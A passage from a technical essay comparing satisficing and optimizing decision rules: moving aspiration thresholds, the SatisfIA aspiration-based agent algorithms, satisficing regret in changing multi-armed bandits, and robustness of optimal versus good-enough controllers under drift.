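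An obvious remedy is to let the threshold move. In the simplest rule, the threshold $A$ moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the latest result $r$ at each step:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \alpha\,(r_n - A_n)$$

If results fall from 80 to 50 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the gap between the threshold and the results starts at 30 and shrinks by a tenth each week. After $n$ weeks it is $30 \times 0.9^n$, which drops below 2 after 26 weeks. Until the threshold gets close to the new level, the agent finds nothing acceptable and keeps searching, maximizing or gambling.

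A larger fraction shortens this period but makes the threshold more sensitive to luck. The last column of the table shows the threshold's standard deviation when results vary independently from week to week with a standard deviation of 10.

| Fraction $\alpha$ | Weeks to come within 2 of the new level | Random variation in the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 53 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 2.3 |
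| 0.3 | 8 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5.8 |

At a fraction of 0.5, a single terrible week with a score of 20 lowers the threshold from 80 to 50.

A steady trend is harder for the threshold to follow than a single drop. If results change by 1 point every week and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the threshold ends up lagging 10 points behind them. The agent is then never satisfied while results are falling, and never looks for anything better while they are rising. The threshold also responds only to results the agent gets, so the new supplier has no effect on it until the agent tries that supplier.

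### Sinking and ratcheting

A threshold that adjusts to results will fall to a harmful level if results do. Suppose the grocery agent requires 98% of the food it sells to be fresh, and a long disruption at its suppliers cuts the fresh share to 90%. After a few months, the agent treats 90% as normal and has no reason to improve when better supplies return. The next disruption may lower its threshold to 80%.

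Designers can prevent this by setting a fixed floor below which the agent stops and asks for help. They might let the profit threshold adapt but keep the freshness threshold fixed. Conditions can still make the floor unreachable, but the agent will then ask for help instead of searching harder.

The opposite danger is that the threshold keeps rising. Suppose plans have scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each week the agent picks at random among those that meet its threshold. With a threshold of 50, the plans it picks average 75, so the threshold rises. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the expected gap between the threshold and 100 shrinks by 5% a week. The threshold reaches about 95 after 45 weeks and 99.5 after 90, when the agent accepts only one plan in 200. An agent that keeps its first acceptable plan avoids this, because its threshold never rises above that plan's score.

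Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) proved in *Case-Based Optimization* that a moving threshold can lead to maximizing. Their decision maker chooses repeatedly among options with unknown but fixed payoff distributions. Its threshold is "realistic," meaning it nearly always moves toward the best average performance so far. The threshold is also "ambitious," meaning it occasionally jumps to a fixed amount above that average, though less and less often. With probability 1, the fraction of the time that the decision maker chooses a best option approaches 100%, whatever the payoffs and the initial threshold.

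Both properties are necessary. A decision maker that is realistic but not ambitious may stick with a poor option forever. One that starts with a very high threshold and never lowers it chooses almost at random, much like the agent with a threshold of 1,000. Gilboa and Schmeidler present their theorem as a point in favor of satisficing, because a simple rule that demands little of the decision maker eventually leads to optimal choice. But the theorem also implies that satisficing protects an agent with a flawed proxy only temporarily.

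The theorem doesn't extend to a changing environment. An option that paid 80 for 1,000 weeks and then pays 50 for 100 weeks still has an average of about 77, so a threshold based on lifetime averages barely changes. The upward jumps also become rare. If they come in weeks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, an agent whose threshold jumps in week 1,024 may not check for better options for another 1,024 weeks. Regular jumps would fix this, but the agent would never settle completely on the best option.

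### Moving thresholds with luck and rivals

Börgers and Sarin (2000), in *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations*, studied a learner that repeats an action more often after a payoff above its threshold and less often after one below it. The threshold moves toward the payoffs the learner receives. They showed that this can improve long-run performance, because the learner doesn't stay dissatisfied with even its best strategy. But it also causes a lasting departure from maximizing called probability matching. For example, if one of two options wins 70% of the time and the other wins the remaining 30%, the learner picks the first option 70% of the time. It wins 58% of rounds, while a maximizer that always picks the first option wins 70%.

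A moving threshold can also help agents that interact. Ray, Karandikar and colleagues (1998) analyzed two satisficers who repeatedly play a simple game such as the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player switches actions only after a payoff below its threshold, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. The thresholds follow past payoffs, with occasional small random shocks. If the thresholds move slowly enough and the shocks are rare enough, both players end up cooperating most of the time. Two maximizers who each considered only the current round would always defect.

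Cooperation between the players isn't always good for everyone else, though. If two grocery agents each choose between high and low prices, they cooperate by both charging high prices. The cooperative result also depends on slow adjustment in a game that stays the same, whereas a changing environment often requires fast adjustment.

### Aiming at a target

All the thresholds so far are minimums, so a higher score never makes an agent dissatisfied. SatisfIA, a research project led by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, instead gives agents a target value or range. In its example, an AI must keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing world GDP. The project calls such targets aspirations and distinguishes them from satisficing, in which more still counts as better. Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer similarly keeps its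 expected score between a floor and a ceiling.

*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* describes the project's simplest method, which makes the *expected* total of some quantity equal a target. The agent plans with a model of the world in four steps:

1. For every situation and action, compute the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent could still reach.
2. Give each action its own target, which is the reachable value closest to the overall target.
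3. Pick one action whose target is at or below the overall target and one whose target is at or above it, and choose between them with probabilities that make the average right.
4. After seeing what happens, set a new target at the same relative position within the new reachable range.

In the worked example, a household robot has to bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives before closing time with probability two thirds, or stay at home. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples.

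| Action | Reachable expected number of apples | Target for this action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

The robot could walk and buy one pack with probability $5/6$ and stay at home otherwise, which averages 2.5 apples. It could also take the bus every time. The bus target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. It meets this target by buying two packs a quarter of the time and one pack otherwise. Since it reaches the market two thirds of the time, it again averages 2.5 apples.

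The post proves that the method hits the target in expectation if the target is within reach at the start and the model correctly predicts the results of actions. But an average alone is a weak safety guarantee. As the post points out, an agent that has to restore the pre-industrial temperature could meet its target on average by randomly causing either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, with the right probabilities. The algorithm is designed to avoid this by keeping each action's target close to the overall one.

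### When the model is out of date

If the environment changes without the agent's knowledge, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose road works reduce the chance that the bus arrives in time from two thirds to one third. The robot still takes the bus and aims for 3.75 apples at the market, but it now brings home an average of 1.25. The road works don't affect walking, but nothing in the algorithm favors it unless the designer adds a criterion that does.

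An agent that notices the change may find that it can no longer reach its target. Suppose the household wants 5 apples and the market starts limiting each customer to one pack. The closest reachable value is 3, and the agent can average 3 only by getting as many apples as possible. The post acknowledges a similar problem even without any change. If the agent takes an action whose reachable range doesn't include the overall target, it behaves like a maximizer or a minimizer from then on. A target below the range can be as bad as one above it, since minimizing a quantity may also require extreme measures.

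One partial solution is to compute the ranges from more moderate policies than the maximizing and minimizing ones. The agent then falls back on a moderate policy when its target is out of range, but it also gives up on some targets it could have reached.

The household in the example also adjusts its target every week, but bases it on need instead of past results. It eats about 21 apples a week and wants 5 in reserve, so it asks for $21 + (5 - x)$, where $x$ is the number left. If the market can supply only 15 apples a week, a target based on past results falls to 15, and the household goes short. The need-based target rises to 26 once the reserve is gone and stays there, so the robot buys every apple it can get. Basing the target on need prevents the agent from accepting a bad situation as normal, but can leave it maximizing indefinitely.

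### Using the leeway for safety

Many policies can usually meet the same target, and SatisfIA's main idea is to use this freedom to choose a safer one. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extended the method to several quantities at once, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. With two quantities, the algorithm approximates the reachable totals by a triangle whose corners come from three reference policies. The agent freely picks one candidate action, adds others that can pull the average back toward the target region, and computes the mixture that gives the first action the highest possible probability.

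Safety criteria can guide the free choice. One criterion discourages actions that stray from a default policy, such as one learned from people. Another limits disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. If each action has only one possible result, an agent that could choose among eight futures has a potential of three bits, and an agent with only one possible future has a potential of zero. Limiting this potential discourages the agent from gaining power, which the target alone wouldn't prevent, but it may also leave the agent with fewer ways to respond to a change.

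Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimizing any of these criteria, since a safety measure can be misspecified like any other objective. They suggest making safer actions more likely while keeping some randomness. Even simple criteria can have surprising effects. Heitzig's group tried two ways to discourage extreme actions in an agent that had to harvest 14 apples in a week and could harvest at most six a day. One made the agent harvest six apples on each of the first two days, and the other made it do nothing for four days and then harvest six on each of the last two.

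These schedules are equally good only if the environment stays fixed. If the daily limit fell to three for the last two days, the first agent would already have its 14 apples, while the second would end the week with eight.

A target range also gives the agent some room to absorb surprises. Dima and colleagues' algorithm can shrink the range over time, which gives the agent more choice of next action but leaves less room later. In one schedule they propose, the range shrinks to a single point by the end of the task, so a late change is harder to absorb than an early one.

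### Learning to hit a target

The group first tried to train agents that learn from experience, before it turned to planning with a given model. *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023) modifies Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates the total future reward each action will bring. The modified agent aims for a set total instead of the highest one.

The simplest version subtracts each reward from the target and aims for the remainder. Dumas gives an example where this fails, with a target of 10 and a first action that yields 15 or 1 with equal probability. After a 1, the agent collects 9 more and finishes on target. After a 15, it would need −5, which is impossible, so it finishes with 15. Its average total is therefore 12.5, not 10. The planning algorithm fixes this in theory by passing on a relative position within the reachable range instead of the remainder.

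The experiments used a repeated bandit problem, a boat-racing game and an empty room with an exit. The method was promising in the bandit problem but fell short in the harder tasks, and Dumas concluded that it wasn't stable enough to replace ordinary maximizing agents. Simple subtraction was more stable than the theoretically better method.

*Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a later account of the project, explains why. An agent that aims for a particular total needs accurate estimates, whereas an ordinary Q-learner only needs estimates that rank the best action first, even if they are all far too low. Early in training the estimates were too low, so the agents began each episode with maximizing actions, whatever their target. They overshot, and later learned to compensate by avoiding reward toward the end of the episode. This is direct evidence that an agent with a modest target can act like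 a maximizer when its model is poor.

One version learned the limits of the reachable range separately. The policies behind those limits had settled after 100,000 training steps in the boat race and the bandit problem. The value estimates were still too low, and the relative method needed a million steps to match simple subtraction. This version also performed poorly in the empty room.

None of these experiments changed the environment during a run, but change is likely to be a particular problem for agents that aim for a set total, because they need accurate estimates. If every reward suddenly halves, an ordinary Q-learner can still choose the best action using its old estimates, but an agent with a set target will fall short until it learns the new values. It can make up some of the shortfall later in the same episode if it subtracts the rewards it has actually received from its target.

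## Do learners that seek good enough lose less when the environment changes?

Learning theorists have studied this question with the multi-armed bandit, a model in which a learner chooses one of several options in each round, such as suppliers, advertisements or medical treatments. Each option, called an arm, gives a random reward around its own average. The learner doesn't know these averages and sees only the reward of the arm it chose, so it has to divide its rounds between arms that have done well so far and arms it knows little about. Theorists measure losses by dynamic regret, the shortfall from the best arm at each moment, or by satisficing regret, the shortfall from a threshold $S$.

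### When nothing changes

If the averages are fixed, the regret of a learner that seeks the best arm has to grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds $T$. The learner must keep returning to arms that look worse, though less and less often, in case its estimates of them are too low. A satisficer can stop checking these arms. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) found that regret can stay bounded for a learner that only has to be reasonably confident that its arm is good enough. Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, proved the stronger result that satisficing regret can stay below a fixed limit however long the learner runs, if at least one arm's average is above the threshold.

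Their algorithm, Simple-Sat, pulls every arm once. After that, it pulls the arm with the highest average so far if that average is at least $S$, and a random arm otherwise. Its total satisficing regret is at most

$$\sum_{i} \left(\Delta_i + \frac{2}{\Delta_i} + \frac{2\Delta_i}{\Delta_*^2}\right)$$

where the sum runs over the arms below the threshold, $\Delta_i$ is how far arm $i$ falls short of it, and $\Delta_*$ is how far the best arm exceeds it. With one arm 0.1 below the threshold and one 0.1 above, the limit is about 40, whether the learner runs for a thousand rounds or a billion. A bad arm can hold the learner's attention only while its record looks better than it should, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with each pull.

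Simpler approaches don't achieve this. UCB1, a standard algorithm that pulls the arm with the highest plausible average, pulls bad arms about $\log T$ times in $T$ rounds. Exploring for a while and then sticking with the winner is worse. If there is a 1% chance that the winner's true average is 0.1 below the threshold, the expected loss over the next million rounds is 1,000.

Satisficing can also reduce the risk of an unusually bad run. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) explains that algorithms with logarithmic ordinary regret have a heavy-tailed regret distribution, so very large losses are rare but still likely enough to matter. It proves that a satisficer can have both constant expected satisficing regret and a light-tailed regret distribution.

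Part of the satisficer's advantage comes from the designer, who supplies a threshold that separates good arms from bad ones. An ordinary learner has to work out that distinction for itself. Michel and colleagues adapted their method from earlier work on learners that know the best arm's average reward. Those learners can achieve constant *ordinary* regret, so a maximizer with the right information can also stop checking other arms.

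### One unannounced change

Suppose the averages change from time to time, dividing the run into $L$ segments. If someone announced every change, the learner could restart Simple-Sat each time, and its satisficing regret would be proportional to $L$. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, proved that when changes are unannounced, even one makes satisficing regret grow with $\log T$, and the best achievable rate for $L$ segments is $L \log T$. They assume that every segment has at least one arm above the threshold.

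Their hard case has only two arms. One averages $S + \Delta$ and the other $S - \Delta$, and they swap places at every change. If there are at least two segments and the run is long enough, any learner's worst-case satisficing regret is at least a constant times

$$\frac{L}{\Delta}\,\log\frac{\Delta^2 T}{L}$$

The logarithm comes from a trade-off between false alarms and slow reactions. In a fixed world, every reward from a good arm adds to the evidence for it, so false alarms soon become negligible. Old rewards don't show that an arm is still good if the world can change, so the learner has to rely on recent ones, which stay noisy throughout the run. Suppose it abandons an arm when the last $n$ rewards look bad. The chance of a false alarm in any one stretch falls exponentially with $n\Delta^2$, but a longer run has more stretches in which one could occur. To keep false alarms rare over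 $T$ rounds, $n$ has to be about $\log T / \Delta^2$. After a real change, the learner pulls a bad arm about that many times and loses $\Delta$ each time, for a total loss of about $\log T/\Delta$.

Zhang and colleagues prove this by showing that a learner with few bad pulls would have to know more about the timing of a change than it can find out. With three or more segments, they hide a short stretch of swapped arms at one of $n$ places in a longer block. A learner that made few bad pulls would pull the second arm mainly during the hidden stretch, so its pulls would reveal the location. But a stretch of about $\log n/(16\Delta^2)$ rounds is too short to locate reliably, so the learner must make at least about $\log n/(128\Delta^2)$ bad pulls per block on average.

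If the environment changes only once, the information each round provides about the date of the change is at most $4\Delta^2$ times the probability that the learner is on the wrong arm. Any learner's total information grows with $\log T$, so the number of rounds it spends on the wrong arm must grow at least as fast.

Constant regret is possible again if one arm stays above the threshold throughout and no arm that is above it ever falls below. For example, suppliers might become more reliable, as long as no reliable supplier becomes unreliable. Simple-Sat then works without modification, and its regret has an upper bound that doesn't depend on $T$ or $L$. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and nobody has yet worked out exactly which kinds of change allow constant regret.

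Satisficing doesn't make a learner robust if it can't tell when its choice has stopped being good enough. Simple-Sat's reliance on lifetime averages is therefore a serious weakness when a good arm can fail. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an arm's reward is 0.9 for 100,000 rounds, then 0.1. The arm's lifetime average stays above the threshold for another 100,000 rounds, during which the learner accumulates a satisficing regret of 40,000.

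### Certify, monitor and reset

The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues propose matches the $L \log T$ rate by judging each arm on its recent rewards:

1. While there is no leader, pull the arms in turn.
2. After each pull, average the arm's most recent rewards over windows of 2, 4, 8 and so on. If any average is above the threshold by at least its margin of error, make the arm the leader.
3. Pull only the leader, and keep testing it on the rewards received since its promotion.
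4. If any average falls below the threshold by more than its margin of error, drop the leader, discard its latest record and go back to pulling the arms in turn.

Short windows catch large drops quickly, while long windows are needed to detect small ones. For a window of $w$ rewards and $K$ arms, the margin of error is

$$\beta(w) = \sqrt{\frac{2(4\log T + \log K)}{w}}$$

The algorithm doesn't need the timing or number of the changes, but it does need the length of the run and a limit on the noise.

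Suppose a run has a million rounds and two arms, one 0.5 above the threshold and one 0.5 below, and rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The margin first drops below 0.5 at a window of 512 rewards, so after the arms swap, the algorithm needs about 500 pulls to detect that its leader has fallen below the threshold. It then needs about 500 pulls of each arm to certify a new leader. Each change therefore leads to about 1,000 pulls of the bad arm, which adds about 500 to the satisficing regret.

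This procedure tends to choose arms well above the threshold. An arm 0.5 above the threshold needs about 512 rewards to qualify, while an arm 0.1 above it needs about 16,000. If both are available, the better one will almost always become leader, and it can lose a fair amount of value before it has to be replaced. This improves on a satisficer that takes the first option that appears acceptable, which may be only slightly above the threshold.

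However, satisficing saves effort only when some arm is well above the threshold. An ambitious threshold makes certification very slow. If the best arm is only 0.01 above the threshold, the margin of error is still too large to certify it after a million rounds, and the algorithm will almost certainly keep pulling the arms in turn until the end. The same happens if no arm meets the threshold.

### Two rates for two kinds of loss

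For dynamic regret, the best rate is about $\sqrt{LT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The table compares the two rates for ten segments, ignoring constants.

| Rounds | Satisficing regret, $L\log T$ | Dynamic regret, $\sqrt{LT}$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 92 | 316 |
| 1 million | 138 | 3,162 |
| 100 million | 184 | 31,623 |

These figures show how the losses grow but not how large they are. In the two-arm example, the satisficing algorithm would lose nearly 5,000 over ten segments, far more than 138. The two columns also count different losses, so they can't be used to compare satisficers and optimizers directly.

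The algorithm's *dynamic* regret in the two-arm case also grows with $\log T$. It is exactly twice the satisficing regret, because a bad pull falls short of the threshold by $\Delta$ and of the better arm by $2\Delta$. The square root comes from a different kind of change. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) proves that no learner can guarantee a dynamic regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, using a case where the leading arm stays as good as before while a neglected arm rises above it. The leading arm's rewards don't reveal this change, so the learner has to keep giving up reward to check the other arm.

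Suppose the leading arm averages 0.5 and the neglected arm 0.3, but the neglected arm may jump to 0.9 at any time. The learner loses an average of 0.2 each time it checks the neglected arm before the jump, and 0.4 for each round it takes to notice the jump afterward. If a single pull is enough to recognize the jump, a learner that makes $N$ evenly spaced checks over a million rounds loses at most about $0.2N + 400{,}000/N$ in total. The best $N$ is about 1,400, which limits the loss to about 570. Both the best $N$ and the loss grow with $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Checking too rarely can lose much more. Garivier and Moulines showed that a learner that pulls the neglected arm only about $\log T$ times, as UCB1 does, can lose on the order of $T/\log T$.

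A satisficer with a threshold below 0.5 can ignore the jump, and its satisficing regret stays at zero. Only drops in its own arm's reward add to its regret, and it can detect those without trying other arms. This easier monitoring problem explains most of the difference between the two rates.

A satisficer can miss substantial rewards when another option improves. One of Garivier and Moulines' simulations has three arms and lasts 10,000 rounds. The first arm averages 0.5, the second 0.3, and the third 0.4, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when the third averages 0.9. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.45 that always played the first arm would have no satisficing regret, but it would earn about 5,000 of the 5,800 available. UCB1 reacted quickly when the third arm improved but took a very long time to leave it after it declined. Two versions of UCB1 that gave more weight to recent rewards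 handled both changes much better.

Missing an improvement can also hurt a satisficer later. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the satisficer's arm averages 0.6, and another arm rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The satisficer stays with its arm. If both averages then fall by 0.2, its arm drops below the threshold and it has to search, while an optimizer that had already moved to the better arm can stay there.

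Shocks that affect all options alike are plausible in practice, and they need not increase an optimizer's regret. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, Min and Russo (2023) simulated a product test with two arms whose averages mostly rose and fell together. In one typical run, both averages fluctuated constantly, but which arm was better changed only five times in 1,000 rounds. The learners' regret depended on how quickly the difference between the arms changed, and hardly at all on the speed of the shared swings. A satisficer with a fixed threshold lacks this protection, because a shared drop can push its arm below the threshold even when the ranking is unchanged.

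### When the best option isn't worth finding

Other work compares satisficing with Thompson sampling, a popular algorithm for learners that seek the best arm. A Thompson sampler tracks which average rewards are plausible for each arm, given the rewards so far. Each round, it draws one plausible set of averages and pulls the arm that would be best if they were true. It therefore pulls each arm with the probability it assigns to that arm being best, and it usually switches arms less often as its uncertainty shrinks.

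Russo and Van Roy give an example where Thompson sampling never settles on an arm. There are infinitely many arms, with payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one pull reveals an arm's payoff exactly. Some untried arm is always better than any arm tried so far, so the Thompson sampler tries a new one every round and gets an average payoff of 0.5. Their satisficing version stops at the first arm with a payoff of at least $1 - \epsilon$, which takes about $1/\epsilon$ tries.

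The discount factor $\alpha$, which gives later rounds less weight, is equivalent to a chance of $1 - \alpha$ in each round that everything the learner has found becomes worthless, so the example also applies to an environment that changes in this way. The payoffs then last for $1/(1-\alpha)$ rounds on average, and over that time the Thompson sampler's expected regret is $1/(2(1-\alpha))$, while the satisficer's is at most $1/\sqrt{1-\alpha}$.

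| Average rounds until payoffs change | Thompson sampling | Satisficer, at most | Satisficer's threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 50 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 |

The thresholds in the last column roughly balance the loss from searching against the loss from settling. With 100 rounds and a threshold of 0.9, for instance, the learner loses about 5 while searching and another 5 by settling for slightly less than the best. The faster the environment changes, the lower the threshold should be.

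However, a learner that maximized its expected discounted reward would also stop at a threshold here, for the same reason that Simon's house seller would accept a good enough offer. The satisficer beats Thompson sampling because Thompson sampling searches too long for the best arm, which reduces the reward it earns.

### Information that expires

Rapid change can have the same effect with only a few arms. The best arm changes before a Thompson sampler can identify it, so the sampler keeps exploring. Min and Russo illustrate this with arms whose averages have a fixed part and a fluctuating part. For example, two arms might have fixed parts of 0.6 and 0.4, with fluctuations that are independent from round to round and have a standard deviation of 1. Past observations don't help predict the next fluctuations, so even a Thompson sampler that has learned the fixed parts perfectly draws new fluctuations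 every round and pulls the arm with the lower fixed part 44% of the time. The satisficing version aims only for the arm with the higher fixed part and soon pulls it almost every time.

More generally, Min and Russo let the learner compete with a *satisficing sequence* of arms instead of the best arm in every round. One such sequence is the best one that changes arms only a few times. Another stays with an arm until its shortfall from the best exceeds a set amount. They proved that the learner's average regret per round relative to the sequence is at most

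$$\sqrt{\Gamma \times I}$$

where $I$ is the amount of information per round about the environment needed to follow the sequence, and $\Gamma$ is the price of information in squared regret. For satisficing Thompson sampling with $K$ arms and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, $\Gamma$ is at most $2\sigma^2 K$.

With two arms, a noise variance of 1 and a million rounds, following the best sequence with ten segments takes at most 0.00013 units of information per round, and the bound on regret is 0.023 per round. If the best arm changes 100,000 times, tracking it could take up to 0.41 units per round, and the bound rises to 1.28. That bound is useless if the arms' average rewards lie between 0 and 1, because no learner could then lose more than 1 per round. But if the ten-segment sequence earns only 0.1 less per round than the optimum, a satisficing learner that follows it is guaranteed a regret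 of at most about 0.12 per round against the optimum.

These satisficers pick a simpler target and try to match it as well as they can, instead of following the threshold rule. Min and Russo's result therefore supports ignoring short-lived information more than it supports stopping at good enough.

An optimizer can ignore short-lived information too. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) describes a choice between two coins that pay a dollar for heads. The first is known to land heads 99% of the time. The second is equally likely to always land heads or always land tails, but in 99% of rounds someone replaces it with a new coin drawn at the same odds. One toss reveals which way the second coin lands, but that knowledge is almost always out of date by the next round. Thompson sampling keeps tossing it and earns at most 75 cents per round, compared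 with 99 cents for staying with the first coin. If there are many coins like the second, but only 1% of them always land heads, Thompson sampling earns at most 2 cents per round.

Their alternative, predictive sampling, draws a plausible *future* and estimates what each arm would pay now if that future were known. In the two-coin game, knowing the future reveals little about the second coin's current state, so that coin's estimated payoff stays between about 25 and 75 cents and the learner never tosses it. Predictive sampling earns 99 cents per round in both games and behaves like Thompson sampling when nothing changes. A satisficer with a threshold of 90 cents would also choose the first coin, but predictive sampling does so without a threshold.

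*Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (Song, Russo and Pacchiano, 2026) extends this with a learner that balances immediate reward against information about which arms will be best later. In one example, the arms' average rewards are redrawn independently every round, so exploration is pointless. The learner always pulls the arm with the higher expected reward and earns 0.35 per round, compared with 0.325 for Thompson sampling.

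In another example, Song and colleagues' learner explores more than a satisficer would. The problem has six arms and 100 rounds, and the arms' average rewards change after round 50. The sixth arm is never the best in the first half, but its average reveals which arm will be best in the second. The learner gives up some early reward to study the sixth arm, then has almost no regret after the change. A satisficer that had found the best arm of the first half, which averages 0.9, would have no reason to pull the sixth arm and would have to start searching again at round 51.

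Satisficers lose less than learners that pursue the best arm without considering how long what they learn will stay useful, but the evidence doesn't show that they lose less than optimizers that account for change.

### Lost reward isn't harm

All of these results measure lost reward, not harm. If the reward is a flawed proxy, as in the stale food example, a harmful arm can pass every test and remain the leader.

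The satisficing algorithm also experiments a lot after a reset. With ten arms and a best arm 0.5 above the threshold, it pulls each arm, even those a sensible person would avoid, about 500 times before it certifies a new leader. In regret, each of these pulls counts as a small loss that ends with the round. That is reasonable for advertisements, but not for a treatment that might kill a patient or an action that could destroy the agent.

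The satisficing algorithm doesn't try other actions while its current favorite is doing well, whereas a learner that tracks the best arm has to keep checking the alternatives. If most untested actions are risky, this makes the satisficer safer during long stable periods. But it does most of its experimenting just after a change, when its estimates are least reliable.

A more direct way to limit bad trials is to give the learner a baseline. Michel and colleagues describe work on "conservative bandits," where one arm provides an acceptable reward and the learner must, with high probability, avoid falling much below that level while it looks for the best arm. This learner is an optimizer, and the baseline constraint limits its losses. In a changing environment, the baseline arm can get worse too, so the learner would have to monitor it just as the satisficer monitors its leader.

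## Do good-enough plans and controllers outlast optimal ones when the system drifts?

A bandit learner can change its choice every round, but the designer of an autopilot or a supply chain often has to choose one design that will run for years while the system around it drifts. Control engineers learned in the 1970s that a design that is optimal for a system can fail after a tiny change in that system.

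### An optimal controller with almost no margin

The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, a standard optimal design, steers a linear system using noisy measurements and minimizes an average of squared errors and squared control effort. Its stability margin is the amount by which the system can change before the controller's corrections make errors grow. When a controller of this type can measure the system's full state exactly, it always has a comfortable margin. For example, the actuator (the motor or valve that carries out the corrections) can double in strength without causing instability.

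*Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that optimal linear-quadratic controllers have no guaranteed stability margins when they have to estimate the state from noisy measurements.

His proof is a small example with two state variables and one actuator. Let $q$ be the weight on errors relative to effort, and $\sigma$ the strength of the random disturbances. The system becomes unstable if the actuator is stronger than the controller assumes by more than the fraction

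$$\frac{1}{\left(2+\sqrt{4+q}\right)\left(2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}\right)}$$

With $q$ and $\sigma$ both at 1, an actuator 5.6% too strong is enough to destabilize the system. That threshold falls to 0.7% when both are 100, and to 0.01% when both are 10,000. The margin shrinks as the designer puts more weight on errors relative to effort.

Many LQG designs do have good margins, but optimality doesn't guarantee them, so Doyle concluded that designers have to test each design. He also suggested making the controller's estimates deliberately less than optimal, by designing for noise that isn't there. In a variant of his example where disturbances enter only through the actuator, the optimal design for $q = \sigma = 1$ tolerates an 8% increase in actuator strength. If the designer assumes disturbances a million times stronger than the real ones, the actuator can become six times as strong, but the controller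 overreacts to measurement errors.

### Robust control optimizes too

Robust control makes this trade explicit. The designer specifies a set of systems the controller might face and picks the controller with the best worst-case performance over that set. On the system the designer considers most likely, this controller usually performs somewhat worse than one optimized for that system.

Suppose a heating controller uses a model of the building to try to correct a fraction $k$ of the temperature error each hour. If the heating is $b$ times as effective as the model assumes, each correction multiplies the error by $1 - bk$. The optimal setting for $b = 1$ is $k = 1$, which removes the whole error in one step. But if new insulation raises $b$ to 2.5, this setting makes each error 1.5 times as large as the last, in the opposite direction. A designer who expects $b$ to stay between 0.5 and 2.5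 gets the best worst case from $k = 2/3$, which removes at least a third of the error each hour if $b$ stays in that range.

| Setting $k$ | Error left after one step when $b = 1$ | Errors shrink as long as $b$ is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50% | 4 |
| 0.67 | 33% | 3 |
| 1 (optimal for $b = 1$) | 0% | 2 |
| 1.5 | 50%, in the opposite direction | 1.33 |

A satisficer that only needs to halve the error each step would accept all four settings. One of them tolerates twice as much change as the optimal setting, and another tolerates less. Accepting a worse score today therefore lets the designer choose a more robust controller, but the designer can't identify that controller from the threshold rule alone.

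### How much error can a plan bear?

Robust satisficing adds the missing criterion. It picks the plan that still meets the threshold under the largest error in the agent's model. The best-known version is info-gap theory, developed by the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim. In *Info-Gap Economics* (Ben-Haim, 2008), it has three ingredients: a model that predicts each plan's score, a performance requirement, and a family of sets $\mathcal{U}(h)$ that contain more and more possible errors as $h$ grows. For a plan $a$ with threshold $t$, the robustness is

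$$\hat h(a, t) = \max\left\{h : \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}(h)} U(a, u) \geq t\right\}$$

Here $U(a,u)$ is the score of plan $a$ if the true conditions are $u$. When the worst score falls in a straight line as $h$ grows, the formula simplifies to

$$\hat h(a, t) = \frac{\text{predicted score} - t}{\text{loss per unit of error}}$$

If the threshold equals a plan's predicted score and any error can lower the score, the plan has no robustness. A plan with a lower predicted score can be more robust if it is less sensitive to errors, so the ranking of two plans can reverse when the threshold changes.

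Suppose a steady plan always scores 80, while a tuned plan scores 100 if conditions hold and 20 if they change. If the chance of a change is $p$, the tuned plan's expected score is $100 - 80p$. A maximizer drops the tuned plan once $p$ passes 0.25, but a satisficer with a threshold of 75 may keep it until $p$ passes 0.3125. Between those values, the satisficer is less robust than the maximizer. At $p = 0.3$, for example, the tuned plan averages 76, which meets the satisficer's threshold but is worse than the steady plan's 80.

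A robust satisficer whose best guess is that nothing will change calculates how large $p$ could be before each plan misses the threshold. At a threshold of 75, the tuned plan meets the threshold for $p$ up to 0.3125, while the steady plan always meets it, so the agent takes the steady plan. At a threshold of 85, the steady plan misses even if nothing changes, so the agent takes the tuned plan, which meets the threshold for $p$ up to 0.1875. The table shows when each rule allows the tuned plan, for values of $p$ between 0 and 1.

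| Rule | Threshold 75 | Threshold 85 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximizer (no threshold) | $p$ up to 0.25 | $p$ up to 0.25 |
| Threshold rule | $p$ up to 0.3125 | $p$ up to 0.1875, then neither plan is acceptable |
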